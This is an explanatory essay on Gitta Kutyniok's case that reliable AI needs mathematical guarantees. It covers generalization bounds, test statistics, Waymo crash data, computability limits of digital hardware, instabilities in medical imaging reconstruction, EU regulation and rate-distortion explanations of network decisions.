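# Gitta Kutyniok's case that trustworthy AI requires mathematical guarantees

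## Why good test results were not enough: the argument of 2021 and 2022

Gitta Kutyniok is a mathematician who holds the Bavarian AI Chair for Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence at Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität (LMU) in Munich. Since about 2021 she has argued, in lectures, interviews and short articles, that artificial intelligence lacks reliability and will not gain it without mathematics. She uses "reliability" interchangeably with "trustworthiness" to cover safety, security, privacy and responsible decisions, which must be unbiased and explainable. She asks for mathematical guarantees, meaning proofs that a system's error stays below a stated bound whenever stated assumptions hold. Developers usually offer the system's measured performance on a sample of cases instead.

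Kutyniok came to AI from applied harmonic analysis, the branch of mathematics that breaks signals and images into simple building blocks. She held chairs in Osnabrück and Berlin before moving to Munich in October 2020. Much of her earlier work concerned medical imaging. She used shearlets, building blocks that suit pictures with sharp edges, to shorten the time patients spend in a magnetic resonance scanner, according to LMU's *Understanding how machines learn* (2021). Shearlets come with the kind of mathematical guarantee she later found lacking in AI. For every picture made of smooth regions with smoothly curved borders, the error of an approximation with N well-chosen shearlets shrinks as fast as 1/N, up to a logarithmic factor. In 2022 she became co-spokesperson of the Konrad Zuse School of Excellence in Reliable AI (relAI), a Munich graduate school to which the German research ministry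 committed 13.8 million euros up to 2027, as LMU's *Reliable knowledge about reliable AI* (2022) reported.

### "No error estimate"

Her argument is about neural networks, the technique behind most current AI. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Its smallest unit, the artificial neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, subtracts a threshold and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. This function usually turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each layer of neurons feeds into the next, and the last layer gives the answer, such as "tumour" or "no tumour" for a scan.

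To build such a system, developers collect examples with known answers and split them into two parts. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights step by step until the network's average error on the first part is small. Developers hold back the second part, the test data, until training is over. Performance on data not used in training is called generalization, and it is what users care about, since they already know the answers to the training examples.

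In the March 2021 interview with LMU, Kutyniok complained that researchers did not yet understand well enough how well networks work. "For example, we have no error estimate for them," she said. The interview also mentions experiments in which slight changes to the setup led to glaring mistakes, and names computer-aided diagnosis and treatment planning as sensitive uses. That October, when she gave the first of the university's AI Lectures, she described training as largely trial and error and said that robustness and insight into a network's decisions were crucial in autonomous driving as well as medical diagnostics (LMU, *AI Lectures*, 2021). She nevertheless expected decisive breakthroughs in the mathematics within a few years.

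Kutyniok's standard example of a small change with a large effect is stickers on a traffic sign that suddenly lead a self-driving car to an entirely wrong decision. She gives it in *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence*, her survey for the 2022 International Congress of Mathematicians, and writes that such problems "can only be tackled by a profound mathematical approach" (Kutyniok, 2022).

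### Three grades of understanding

Kutyniok gave her fullest early statement of the case in her editorial for *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2022), an issue of Digitale Welt, a German business magazine on digitalization. She begins with failures: robot accidents, hacker attacks, systems that are easy to manipulate, and one-sided decisions that nobody can explain. Lack of reliability, she writes, is one of the main problems worldwide in the use of AI, and the European Union's AI Act and the German government's AI strategy set strict reliability requirements.

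Meeting these requirements takes a deep understanding of the algorithms. Kutyniok distinguishes heuristic, empirical and theoretical understanding, each giving more certainty than the one before. The editorial doesn't define these terms, but heuristic understanding presumably consists of rules of thumb about what tends to work, empirical understanding of measurements, and theoretical understanding of proofs. The details of the AI Act were still unsettled when she wrote, but she concludes that theoretical understanding is indispensable whatever they turn out to be, because it gives the most certainty. The reliability of a neural network is determined by its error in generalizing from known to unknown data. She also touches on explanation methods and the limits of digital hardware, two subjects she developed later.

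Kutyniok puts testing second here, but she does not write that it is worthless or that it can never establish reliability. Her stronger sentences, such as the one about traffic signs, are about how to fix unreliability. The same is true of her statement in a February 2024 preprint, *How Can Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Be Ensured?*, that the lack of reliability "can only be resolved by a deep mathematical understanding" of training and decision procedures. One could accept that only mathematics can repair a fragile network and still think that a large enough test would show whether the repair had worked.

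Even if theory gives the "highest" certainty, it is "indispensable" only if sensitive uses require that much, and the editorial does not argue that they do. Regulators, for example, approve medicines based on clinical trials, sometimes without a good understanding of how the drug works.

Kutyniok writes in the editorial that mathematics makes it possible to analyse the performance of AI systems precisely and to rule out problems provably "within model situations". That last phrase is an important qualification, because a proof gives certainty about a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, while a test gives less certainty, but about the real system. Which is worth more in a hospital depends on how well the model fits the hospital, so certainty alone is not enough to rank proofs above tests.

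### Where the error comes from

What would a theoretical understanding consist of? Kutyniok's survey answers with an inequality that splits a network's error into three parts. Write $\mathcal{R}(\Phi)$ for the true average error of a network $\Phi$ over all possible inputs, and $\widehat{\mathcal{R}}(\Phi)$ for its average error on the training examples. Let $\Phi^0$ be the network that training produces. Then

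$$\mathcal{R}(\Phi^0) \le \Big[\widehat{\mathcal{R}}(\Phi^0) - \inf_{\Phi}\widehat{\mathcal{R}}(\Phi)\Big] + 2\sup_{\Phi}\big|\mathcal{R}(\Phi)-\widehat{\mathcal{R}}(\Phi)\big| + \inf_{\Phi}\mathcal{R}(\Phi).$$

The first term is the training error, here meaning how far the algorithm fell short of the best fit to the training data. The middle term is the out-of-sample error, the largest gap between training performance and true performance for any network of the chosen size and shape. It counts twice because it enters the argument twice, once in going from the true error of $\Phi^0$ to its training error, and once in going from the best training fit to the best true fit. The last term is the approximation error, which remains even with the best possible network of that size and shape.

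Mathematicians knew most about the approximation error in 2022. The out-of-sample error was the hard one, the "holy grail" as Kutyniok reports others calling it. A classical bound says that with probability $1-\delta$ it is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{VCdim} + \log(1/\delta)}{m}},$$

where m is the number of training examples and VCdim, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class of networks is. For large networks this is useless. If the dimension is one million, then a million training examples give a bound of about 1, and an error rate can never exceed 1 anyway. Getting down to 0.05 would take some 400 million examples. Real networks do far better than that. Test error often falls again as a network grows past the size at which it can fit its training data perfectly, a pattern researchers call double descent, and the classical bound offers no explanation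 for it.

### What a test can prove

The main objection to the contrast between testing and theory is that a test yields a mathematical bound too, and a much better one. Suppose a network has finished training and someone tries it on n fresh cases, drawn independently from the population on which it will work. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the measured error rate is off by t or more:

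$$P\big(|\text{measured} - \text{true}| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

If the right-hand side is 5% and n is 10,000, then t is 0.0136, so ten thousand cases are enough to estimate the error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. This margin does not depend on the size of the network, because the test concerns a single network that no longer changes. The classical bound has to account for size because it must hold at once for every network that training might have produced.

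By the definition at the start of this section, the test bound is a mathematical guarantee that holds with a stated probability. So "no error estimate" was too strong in 2021, taken literally. The missing estimate was one derived from the network's design and training before any test. The test bound also has conditions that people break in practice. Ten thousand scans from five hundred patients are not ten thousand independent cases, and a team that keeps adjusting its network after looking at the test results no longer has fresh test cases.

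Testing requires a great many trials when failures must be very rare. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is about $e^{-pn}$, which drops to 5% when pn reaches 3. So n trials without a failure show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Demonstrating a lower rate would take about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

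### The driving record

In 2016 that looked like a strong reason to want something other than road tests. Ten years later, one company has nearly driven the distance. Loupia (2026) reported in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* that Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, had covered 271 million miles without a human driver by its September 2026 update. Waymo's safety pages give more detailed figures through March 2026, covering 220.6 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They compare Waymo with human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas and on the same kinds of road, with extra weight on the districts where Waymo drives most. The figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

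An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, examined federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

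| Outcome | Driverless miles | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 220.6 million | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% | 82–99% |
| Any reported injury (Waymo) | 220.6 million | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment (Waymo) | 220.6 million | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% | 77–86% |
| Police-reportable crash (IIHS) | about 50 million | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% | 60–76% |

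The intervals in the last column are calculated from the crash counts given or implied by the published figures, and they treat the human rate as exact. They are widest for the worst crashes, where Waymo's percentages imply only three events against an expected fifty. They also leave out errors in how the Waymo and human rates are compared, which may matter more. For example, Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 73%, which is still large. The IIHS result varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

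The question remains open for deaths alone, because Waymo's main categories combine them with serious injuries, and even 271 million miles without a death would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's threshold. The evidence on injuries is strong, and it comes from counting them, without any error bound for a neural network. This makes driving an awkward example for Kutyniok's case. She told Computer Vision News (2023) that with self-driving cars "we are not as far as we thought", which she took as a sign of the limits of digital hardware. That remark is now out of date in the cities where Waymo operates.

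This driving record does not refute her argument, though. The evidence was gathered only after the cars were on public streets, so the people there were part of the test. After each software change, it is also unclear how much the earlier miles still count. Few medical systems will ever build up a record of this size for a rare condition.

### When the cases change

More miles in the same cities would not extend the Waymo figures to other conditions. Those cities get no significant snowfall, and the human comparison rates exclude freeways, so the record supports no estimate for a winter in Munich. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases developers used to train or test a system and those that arise in use. A hospital also creates such a shift when it replaces its scanner. Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the test cases come from the population the system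 will serve. When they don't, the inequality no longer justifies the 1.4 points.

The classical bound in generalization theory rests on the same assumption, with training cases in place of test cases. In Kutyniok's inequality, the true error is an average over a fixed set of inputs, each with a fixed weight. If the inputs change, the proof is still correct, but it covers only the old ones. An average can also hide the failure she worries about most, because a sign with stickers on it is a rare input that contributes almost nothing to the mean. A network can therefore have a good test score and a good generalization bound and still be easy to fool.

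Theory can add a statement about cases that nobody has sampled, provided someone can describe in advance how they will differ from the sampled ones. One example is a theorem from Kutyniok's group about graph neural networks, which process data attached to the points of a network, such as the atoms of a molecule or the members of a social network. A system trained on some graphs will have to work on others, perhaps of quite different size. In *Transferability of Spectral Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, Levie, Huang and colleagues (2019), including Kutyniok, studied when the system's behaviour carries over to these other graphs.

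They assume that both graphs are samples of the same continuous space, as two wire meshes of different fineness can represent the same curved surface. Start with a signal s on that space, one that does not oscillate too fast. There are two ways to process it. One applies the network's filter f directly on the space. The other samples the signal at the points of the graph (an operation S), applies the filter there, and interpolates the result back to the space (R). Each domain has a Laplacian, an operator that measures how strongly a signal varies from place to place. Call it $\mathcal{L}$ on the space and $\Delta$ on the graph. The theorem bounds the difference between the two routes:

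$$\|f(\mathcal{L})s - R f(\Delta) S s\| \le C_1\,\|\mathcal{L}s - R\Delta S s\| + C_2\,\|s - RSs\|.$$

The first term on the right is small if the graph's Laplacian approximates that of the space. The second is small if sampling and interpolating lose little of the signal. Two graphs that are each close to the space must then be close to each other. The result extends from single filters to whole networks and doesn't require training on varied graphs. To check this, the authors trained a network on a single graph and tried it on others, and its performance dropped only partly.

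This result guarantees behavior under a change of cases, which no held-out test does. But it ensures only that the network does nearly the same thing on both graphs, so a network that is wrong on the first will be wrong on the second. *Reliable AI*, Kutyniok's 2024 lecture slides, accordingly presents transferability as a subproblem of generalization. The guarantee also assumes that the graphs share an underlying space. Levie and colleagues find this assumption natural for meshes and molecules, but simply postulate such a space for citation networks. They also say that no universal analysis can settle when the right-hand side of the bound is small, so someone has to judge that empirically from the data.

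A later result from the group comes closer to a full bound on performance. In *Generalization Analysis of Message Passing Neural Networks on Large Random Graphs*, Maskey, Levie and colleagues (2022) study graphs drawn from random models, with a different model for each class. Their bound on the gap between training and true error gets tighter with more training graphs and with more points in each graph, so a complex network can learn from few examples if the examples are large. In 2024 Kutyniok wrote that researchers had reached error bounds in many settings, "though often specialized".

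Error bounds for the largest networks have improved since her 2022 survey. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds for language models whose size and training data grow together. These bounds depend on how compactly the trained weights can be stored. The gap they allow between training error and true error narrows as the models grow, whereas the classical bound would get worse. But they limit only the average error in predicting the next piece of text, on text of the same kind as the training data, so a doctor would still have to test a system to learn how often it will miss a tumour.

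## The theorems on digital computers and their bearing on medical imaging, 2022 to 2025

In her early statements, Kutyniok said mathematicians had yet to find guarantees for neural networks. Since February 2022 she has also argued that some guarantees cannot exist on today's computers. She developed this argument with Holger Boche, an information theorist at the Technical University of Munich, and Adalbert Fono, a mathematician at LMU, beginning with *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware* (2022). A digital computer works with finitely many digits, so it has to approximate quantities that vary continuously, such as the brightness of a point in a scan. The approximation is guaranteed only if the computer can also limit the error, and for some problems no program can do this.

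### What a digital machine can compute

The standard model of a digital computer is the Turing machine, which manipulates symbols step by step according to fixed rules and never runs out of time or memory. A real number is computable if some Turing machine, told how accurate the answer must be, returns a fraction that close to it. The number π is computable, for example. A function f is Turing-computable if a machine can do the same for f(x) while asking for x as accurately as it likes. For every N it must produce a fraction q with

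$$|q - f(x)| \le 2^{-N}$$

after finitely many steps, and therefore after reading only finitely many digits of x.

Addition, multiplication and square roots all meet this definition, but testing whether two numbers are equal does not. If the numbers differ, the machine will detect the difference once it has read enough digits, but if they are equal, it will go on reading forever. Functions that jump from one value to another fail to meet the definition for the same reason.

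The theorems use Banach–Mazur computability, a weaker notion that only requires a function to turn computable sequences of inputs into computable sequences of outputs. A function that is not computable in this weaker sense is also not computable under the definition above, which makes the negative results stronger.

### Dividing by almost nothing

The smallest example is the pseudo-inverse of a single number a, which is 1/a, or 0 when a = 0. Suppose the machine has read the digits 0.00000 so far. The right answer is 0 if a is 0, but a million if a is 0.000001. Reading more digits doesn't help if they are also zeros. The machine has to answer at some point, and its answer will be wrong by at least half a million for some number that begins with the digits it has read.

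The difficulty remains even if the machine can inspect a program that generates a, and not only the digits. For any computer program P, let a be $2^{-q}$ if P stops after q steps and 0 if P never stops. Running P for long enough gives a to any accuracy. A machine that could tell whether the pseudo-inverse of a is 0 or at least 2 could therefore decide whether P ever stops, and Turing's work of 1936 implies that no machine can decide this for every program.

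Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2022), in *Turing meets Moore-Penrose*, prove the result for matrices with at least two rows and two columns. The pseudo-inverse of a matrix gives the best available solution to a system of linear equations, including systems with no exact solution or with many. The theorem rules out any algorithm that computes it for all such matrices with a finite error bound, even if the matrices have norm at most $\sqrt{2}$. The proof puts the number a into a corner of a matrix:

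$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&a\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{has pseudo-inverse}\quad \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1/a\end{pmatrix}\ \text{if } a\neq 0, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\ \text{if } a=0.$$

Computers can still invert matrices. Boche and colleagues show that a correct program exists for each individual computable matrix, and that one program can serve all matrices of full rank. One program is also enough if every entry is known to be either exactly 0 or larger than some fixed size. No single program can handle every matrix without such information.

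Engineers usually avoid the problem by computing something slightly different, a technique called regularization. For example, they might replace 1/a with a/(a² + 0.01).

| a | Pseudo-inverse | a/(a² + 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.990 |

The denominator never falls below 0.01 and the slope of the function never exceeds 100. Knowing a to within 0.00001 therefore fixes the answer to within 0.001, and any laptop can compute it with that accuracy guaranteed. The guarantee is for a different quantity, as the row for 0.1 shows. But the computable answer is also the more sensible one when a scanner picks up some feature of the body with a sensitivity of 0.000001, because the scan then contains almost no information about that feature and dividing by a would multiply the noise by a million.

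### Reconstructing an image

An inverse problem is the task of recovering an unknown object from indirect measurements. In the linear case one writes y = Ax + e, where x is the image as a list of N brightness values, the matrix A describes the scanner, y contains the m measurements and e is noise. Short scans mean fewer measurements than unknowns, so many images fit the data. A method called basis pursuit chooses the one with the smallest sum of absolute values:

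$$\min_x \|x\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|Ax-y\|_2\le\varepsilon.$$

For N ≥ 2, m < N and a tolerance ε between 0 and 1/4, Boche and colleagues prove that no Banach–Mazur computable function stays within 1/4 of a solution for every matrix A up to a certain size and every y of length at most 1. For the lasso, a related method that uses a penalty in place of the strict tolerance, the distance is 1/8. They also prove that an error of at least 1/10 is unavoidable on a set of problems that are all well-conditioned by the usual measures. The theorems apply to every algorithm, whether or not it uses a neural network.

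The three authors drew on ideas from Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen, whose 2022 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) also covers randomized algorithms. Colbrook and his co-authors construct classes of problems in which an algorithm can get K − 2 digits right from a few training examples but needs arbitrarily many to get K − 1 right. No algorithm can reliably get K digits right.

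The proof in the Munich paper needs only two pixels and one measurement. Let y = 1 and let A be either (1 + δ, 1) or (1, 1 + δ) for a tiny δ. Basis pursuit puts all the brightness into the pixel that the scanner sees slightly better, so the solutions are

$$\left(\tfrac{1-\varepsilon}{1+\delta},\,0\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \left(0,\,\tfrac{1-\varepsilon}{1+\delta}\right).$$

The theorem shows that a digital machine given A to finitely many digits can't always determine which of two solutions basis pursuit selects. The two solutions are quite different images, but they fit the measurement almost equally well, so the data contain no real evidence about which pixel is bright. Basis pursuit merely has a rule for choosing between them, and a machine that could follow the rule would be no closer to the patient's true image.

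Compressed sensing, the theory behind many fast scans, gives conditions on A under which, if the true image is simple enough, every image that nearly fits the data and has nearly the smallest norm must be close to the true one. An approximate solution is then good enough. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen used conditions of this type to show that accurate and stable networks can be computed for some problems. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) summarizes their work as showing that no training algorithm succeeds in general, but that one can compute such networks for problems like imaging from few Fourier measurements, the type that magnetic resonance scanners take.

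The theorem also treats the matrix A as part of the input, so it concerns a single program that must work for all scanners of a given size. A hospital uses one scanner at a time, and engineers know most of its matrix in advance, though many machines re-estimate the sensitivity of their receiver coils for each patient. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok acknowledge that a solver built for one fixed problem may work on digital hardware.

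### Classifiers, training and rounding

*Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024), which Kutyniok co-wrote, proves that a classifier is not computable if two of its classes come arbitrarily close to each other. For example, suppose a program must call a tumour "small" below 20 millimetres and "large" from 20 upwards. A rough measurement is enough to classify a tumour of 20.3 millimetres. But if the tumour is exactly 20 millimetres, no measurement of finite accuracy can rule out that it is slightly smaller.

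They add that no algorithm can recognize every case in which an approximation to a non-computable function has gone wrong, and they connect this with the question of whether AI systems can detect when their own answers are unreliable. A cautious medical system can still avoid errors by withholding a decision in borderline cases. For example, if the cutoff between small and large tumours is 20 millimetres, a program that measures to within 0.1 millimetres can avoid every misclassification by labelling measurements above 20.1 "large" and those below 19.9 "small", and referring the rest to a doctor.

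The results on training follow the same pattern. Under mild conditions, for any algorithm that turns n examples into the weights of a network of a given shape, there is a network of that shape whose exact behaviour the algorithm never recovers, whichever n examples it gets. But Boche and colleagues show that an algorithm can always match the training examples if a small error is acceptable.

Their paper also deals with the objection that real computers round everything anyway. Rounding to a fixed set of values, known as quantization, leaves only finitely many possible images of a given size, and a program could list the right answer for each. Every classifier on such images is therefore computable. For greyscale images of 512 by 512 pixels with 256 brightness levels, the list would have more than $10^{600{,}000}$ entries, so a computable problem can still be infeasible in practice.

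The paper warns that if the original problem is continuous and not computable, no algorithm can check for every input whether rounding has left the answer roughly unchanged. This affects proofs more than hospitals, which can measure on a sample of cases how often finer rounding would change a diagnosis.

### A machine that holds exact numbers

A Blum–Shub–Smale machine, named after the three mathematicians who proposed it in 1989, stores real numbers exactly and does exact arithmetic with them. It can also check in one step whether one number is smaller than, larger than or equal to another. It can therefore compute the pseudo-inverse of a number a with a single test, returning 0 if a equals 0 and 1/a otherwise.

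In *Inverse Problems are Solvable on Real Number Signal Processing Hardware* (2022), Boche, Fono and Kutyniok prove that a single Blum–Shub–Smale machine can solve basis pursuit for every real matrix, measurement and tolerance. They rewrite the task in terms of polynomial equations and inequalities, which a method going back to the logician Alfred Tarski solves in finitely many steps if the arithmetic is exact. For magnetic resonance data, which are complex numbers, they have to change the problem slightly, because the size of a complex number involves a square root, which the machine cannot compute exactly. A Turing machine can handle square roots because it only has to approximate them. Part of the difference between the two machines therefore comes from different definitions of a successful computation.

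Nobody has built a Blum–Shub–Smale machine, as the paper acknowledges, and physical limits on precision are an obstacle to building one. An analog circuit that holds a voltage to one part in a thousand cannot distinguish 0 from 0.000001. On the pseudo-inverse example, it would do worse than a laptop, which works with about 16 significant digits.

Colbrook, Antun and Hansen found that the limits apply even to this ideal machine if it receives only approximations of its inputs. Boche and colleagues reply that this assumption removes the machine's main advantage, the exact handling of real numbers. They are right about what the ideal machine can do, but scanners produce noisy measurements, so approximate input is the relevant case for medicine. Boche and colleagues write that the effects of noise inside the machine still need study.

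### Does digital hardware explain the failures?

Drawing on these theorems, Kutyniok has publicly suggested that digital hardware may explain the instabilities of neural networks and the slow progress on self-driving cars that she noted in 2023. She thinks reliable AI may need neuromorphic hardware, which imitates nerve cells, or quantum or other analog devices. In her 2024 slides, *Reliable AI*, she concedes that one can handle non-computable problems in practice when limited precision is enough.

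Boche and colleagues were more careful about instabilities in the first paper, writing that the computational barrier "may not be connected to today's instabilities". The two are probably unconnected. A trained network consists of sums, products and a simple nonlinear function, so a digital machine can compute its output to any accuracy. If the network turns a harmless change in the data into a false tumour, an exact analog machine running the same network would show the same false tumour.

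Developers often train large networks with 16-bit numbers, and sometimes with 8-bit ones, because higher precision brings them little benefit. This suggests that the hardware's limited precision during training isn't what makes networks unreliable. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) suggests that the training procedure is responsible. For many simple classification problems, accurate and stable networks exist, but standard training with a fixed architecture produces a network that is either inaccurate or unstable. Waymo's cars also achieved the safety record described earlier using digital computers.

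### The imaging experiments

Concern about instability in medical imaging goes back largely to *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019), which PNAS published in 2020. Antun, Hansen and three colleagues tested six trained networks for magnetic resonance imaging and computed tomography. For a network f they searched for a small change r to the image that would alter the reconstruction as much as possible, in essence by maximizing

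$$\tfrac12\|f(y+Ar)-f(y)\|^2-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|r\|^2,$$

where λ sets the price of a larger change. Changes almost invisible to the eye produced severe artefacts. The team also added small details to the images and varied the number of measurements. A detail the size of a small tumour could disappear from the reconstruction, and some networks gave worse images when they received more data.

Martin Genzel, Jan Macdonald and Maximilian März reached a different conclusion in a 2020 study. They ran the same type of worst-case search against ordinary trained networks and total-variation minimization, a classical method with proven robustness, and found that the networks were about as robust without any special defences. Their tests ranged from artificial signals to real knee scans from a public data set. One likely reason for the disagreement is that they added noise to the training data, which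 teaches a network not to react to every small change.

Later evidence also makes it hard to single out neural networks. According to the review *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI*, Darestani and colleagues found that classical methods also suffer from instabilities and false details, and that networks were more robust. A 2025 review, *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, reports that perfect accuracy, stability and freedom from invented details cannot be achieved together, but it recommends similar caution for learned and conventional ways of speeding up a scan.

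A short calculation shows why such a trade-off exists. Suppose two images differ by 1 because only one of them contains a small tumour, while their measurements differ by just 0.01. A method that recovers both images correctly must magnify the difference in the measurements a hundredfold, so it is unstable. If the method magnifies differences at most tenfold, its two reconstructions differ by at most 0.1, and at least one of them is wrong by 0.45 or more. This result doesn't depend on the type of computer, so it holds for a Blum–Shub–Smale machine as well as a laptop. The only remedies are more measurements or reliable prior knowledge about what bodies look like.

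### The case for analog hardware

New hardware would therefore not remove this source of instability, and some of the devices on Kutyniok's list would still be subject to Turing's limits. Intel's Loihi chips, among the best-known neuromorphic processors, are digital circuits. Boche and colleagues point out that digital quantum computers may be faster than ordinary computers but cannot compute anything that ordinary computers can't. Only analog devices could in principle compute more, and only to the extent that they come close to exact arithmetic.

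The stronger argument for neuromorphic chips is that they would save energy. Boche and colleagues expect enormous savings from running AI on them, partly because the chips can compute where they store the data. This argument doesn't depend on any theorem about computability, and engineers can test it by measuring power use.

Kutyniok has a professional stake in the question. She and Boche acknowledge support from Next Generation AI Computing (gAIn), which is financed by the Bavarian and Saxon science ministries. Boche has also received federal money for a project on computing models for neuromorphic hardware. This funding is relevant to the claim that reliable AI may need new hardware, which goes well beyond what the theorems establish. It doesn't affect the proofs, which other mathematicians can check.

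## European regulation and the call to define legal terms mathematically, 2023 to 2026

In her 2022 editorial, Kutyniok mentioned the planned AI Act as one reason to want reliable AI. By 2024 she was raising regulation at the start of her talks. In *Reliability of Artificial Intelligence*, her slides for a lecture in Barcelona that March, Kutyniok (2024) lists two sources of "strong requirements for reliability". One is the EU AI Act, which places its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The other is the G7 Hiroshima AI Process, through which the G7 countries agreed in 2023 on guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. On the same slide she describes the "major challenge" as deriving a profound mathematical understanding.

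An August 2024 keynote by Kutyniok, subtitled "From Legal Requirements to Neuromorphic Computing", opens the same way, as does the lecture abstract in the University of Vienna's *Reliability of Artificial Intelligence*. However, in her abstract for a talk at a conference for the mathematician Stéphane Mallat's 60th birthday, she called the lack of reliability a major drawback without naming any law.

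### The column in Harvard Data Science Review

A law that requires reliability does not automatically require mathematics. In *How Can Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Be Ensured?*, Kutyniok argued that the two are connected. Harvard Data Science Review published the column in April 2025, after the February 2024 preprint mentioned earlier.

Kutyniok writes that in future, practitioners will often have neither a system's training data nor any information about how its developers trained it. Yet rules such as the AI Act often require a "right to explanation". Explainability methods are meant to fill this gap by showing which parts of an input led a model to its output. She adds that to satisfy legal requirements, these methods must themselves be reliable, "a fact which is often ignored". She therefore prefers methods with a theoretical basis, either in Shapley values (a rule from game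 theory for dividing credit among players) or in information theory, as in her own group's work.

At the end of the column, Kutyniok argues that certifying AI systems automatically requires mathematical definitions of terms such as the "right to explanation". Without them, she warns, there will be "free interpretation depending on economic demands".

Kutyniok is clearly right about automated certification, because a program cannot check a condition that nobody has written down exactly. Human assessors are used to vague terms, and courts have worked with "reasonable care" for centuries. But her worry about business interests applies to human assessment too. The AI Act lets the providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, assess their own compliance, which gives them a strong incentive to interpret vague terms leniently.

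### The smallest set that keeps the answer

Her group had proposed a formal definition of an explanation in 2019, two years before the European Commission proposed the Act. In *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) call a set of input features relevant if the network's output hardly changes when one keeps those features and randomizes the rest. The explanation is the smallest such set. The term "rate-distortion" comes from data compression, where the aim is also to find the shortest description that loses little information.

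Suppose a bank's program approves a loan if the applicant has a steady income ($x_1$) and also has either savings ($x_2$) or a guarantor ($x_3$). This is the classifier "$x_1$ and ($x_2$ or $x_3$)". An applicant with an income and savings but no guarantor is the input (1,1,0), and the program approves the loan. Now keep some of these facts and decide the others by tossing a fair coin:

| Facts kept | Chance that the loan is still approved |
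|---|---|
| none | 3/8 |
| income | 3/4 |
| savings | 1/2 |
| no guarantor | 1/4 |
| income, savings | 1 |
| income, no guarantor | 1/2 |
| savings, no guarantor | 1/2 |

Keeping the income alone preserves the approval in three cases out of four, since it fails only when both coins come up 0. Keeping income and savings fixes the output completely. The formal condition for a set S to be δ-relevant is

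$$P\big(\Phi(y)=\Phi(x)\,\big|\,y_S=x_S\big)\ge\delta,$$

where Φ is the classifier, x the actual input and y the partly randomized one. With δ = 0.75 the explanation of this approval is "income". With δ = 0.9 it is "income and savings".

For networks that return a score between 0 and 1, Macdonald and colleagues define the expected distortion D(S) as half the mean squared change in the score. They then look for the smallest set S that keeps D(S) below a chosen limit.

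Finding this set is very hard in general. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019), Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues prove that for any δ from 1/2 up to but not including 1, deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k features exists is complete for the class NP^PP. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels has about $10^{236}$ candidate sets, and checking even one of them exactly means counting how many random completions preserve the output. Sampling can approximate that count, but the number of candidate sets remains a problem. Keeping all d features gives a set at most d times too large. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ for any α above 0, so in the worst case none can guarantee a result much better than keeping every feature, which explains nothing.

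This result concerns the worst case. *On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs* (2022) notes that the proof treats the classifier as a Boolean circuit, a formula built from "and", "or" and "not". Neural networks of moderate size can represent such circuits, so the theorem covers networks as a class, but a particular trained network may be much easier to explain.

In practice the group solves a softer problem. Each feature gets a weight between 0 and 1 in place of a yes or no, and the method minimizes

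$$D(s)+\lambda\|s\|_1,$$

where λ is the price of keeping more of the input. An algorithm improves the weights step by step until it can find no better ones nearby. Macdonald and colleagues report that this method, rate-distortion explanation (RDE), outperformed established methods on two image data sets, especially when the explanation had to be small. But the comparison in Kutyniok's slides plots distortion against the share of pixels kept, and distortion is what RDE minimizes, so some advantage was to be expected. Others have since taken up the method. For example, *An Explainable Attention Model for Cervical Precancer Risk Classification using Colposcopic Images* (2024) applies the relaxed version to a network that sorts images into high and low risk. A doctor who sees the highlighted region gets a useful hint about what the network responded to, but no guarantee that it is the smallest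 sufficient region.

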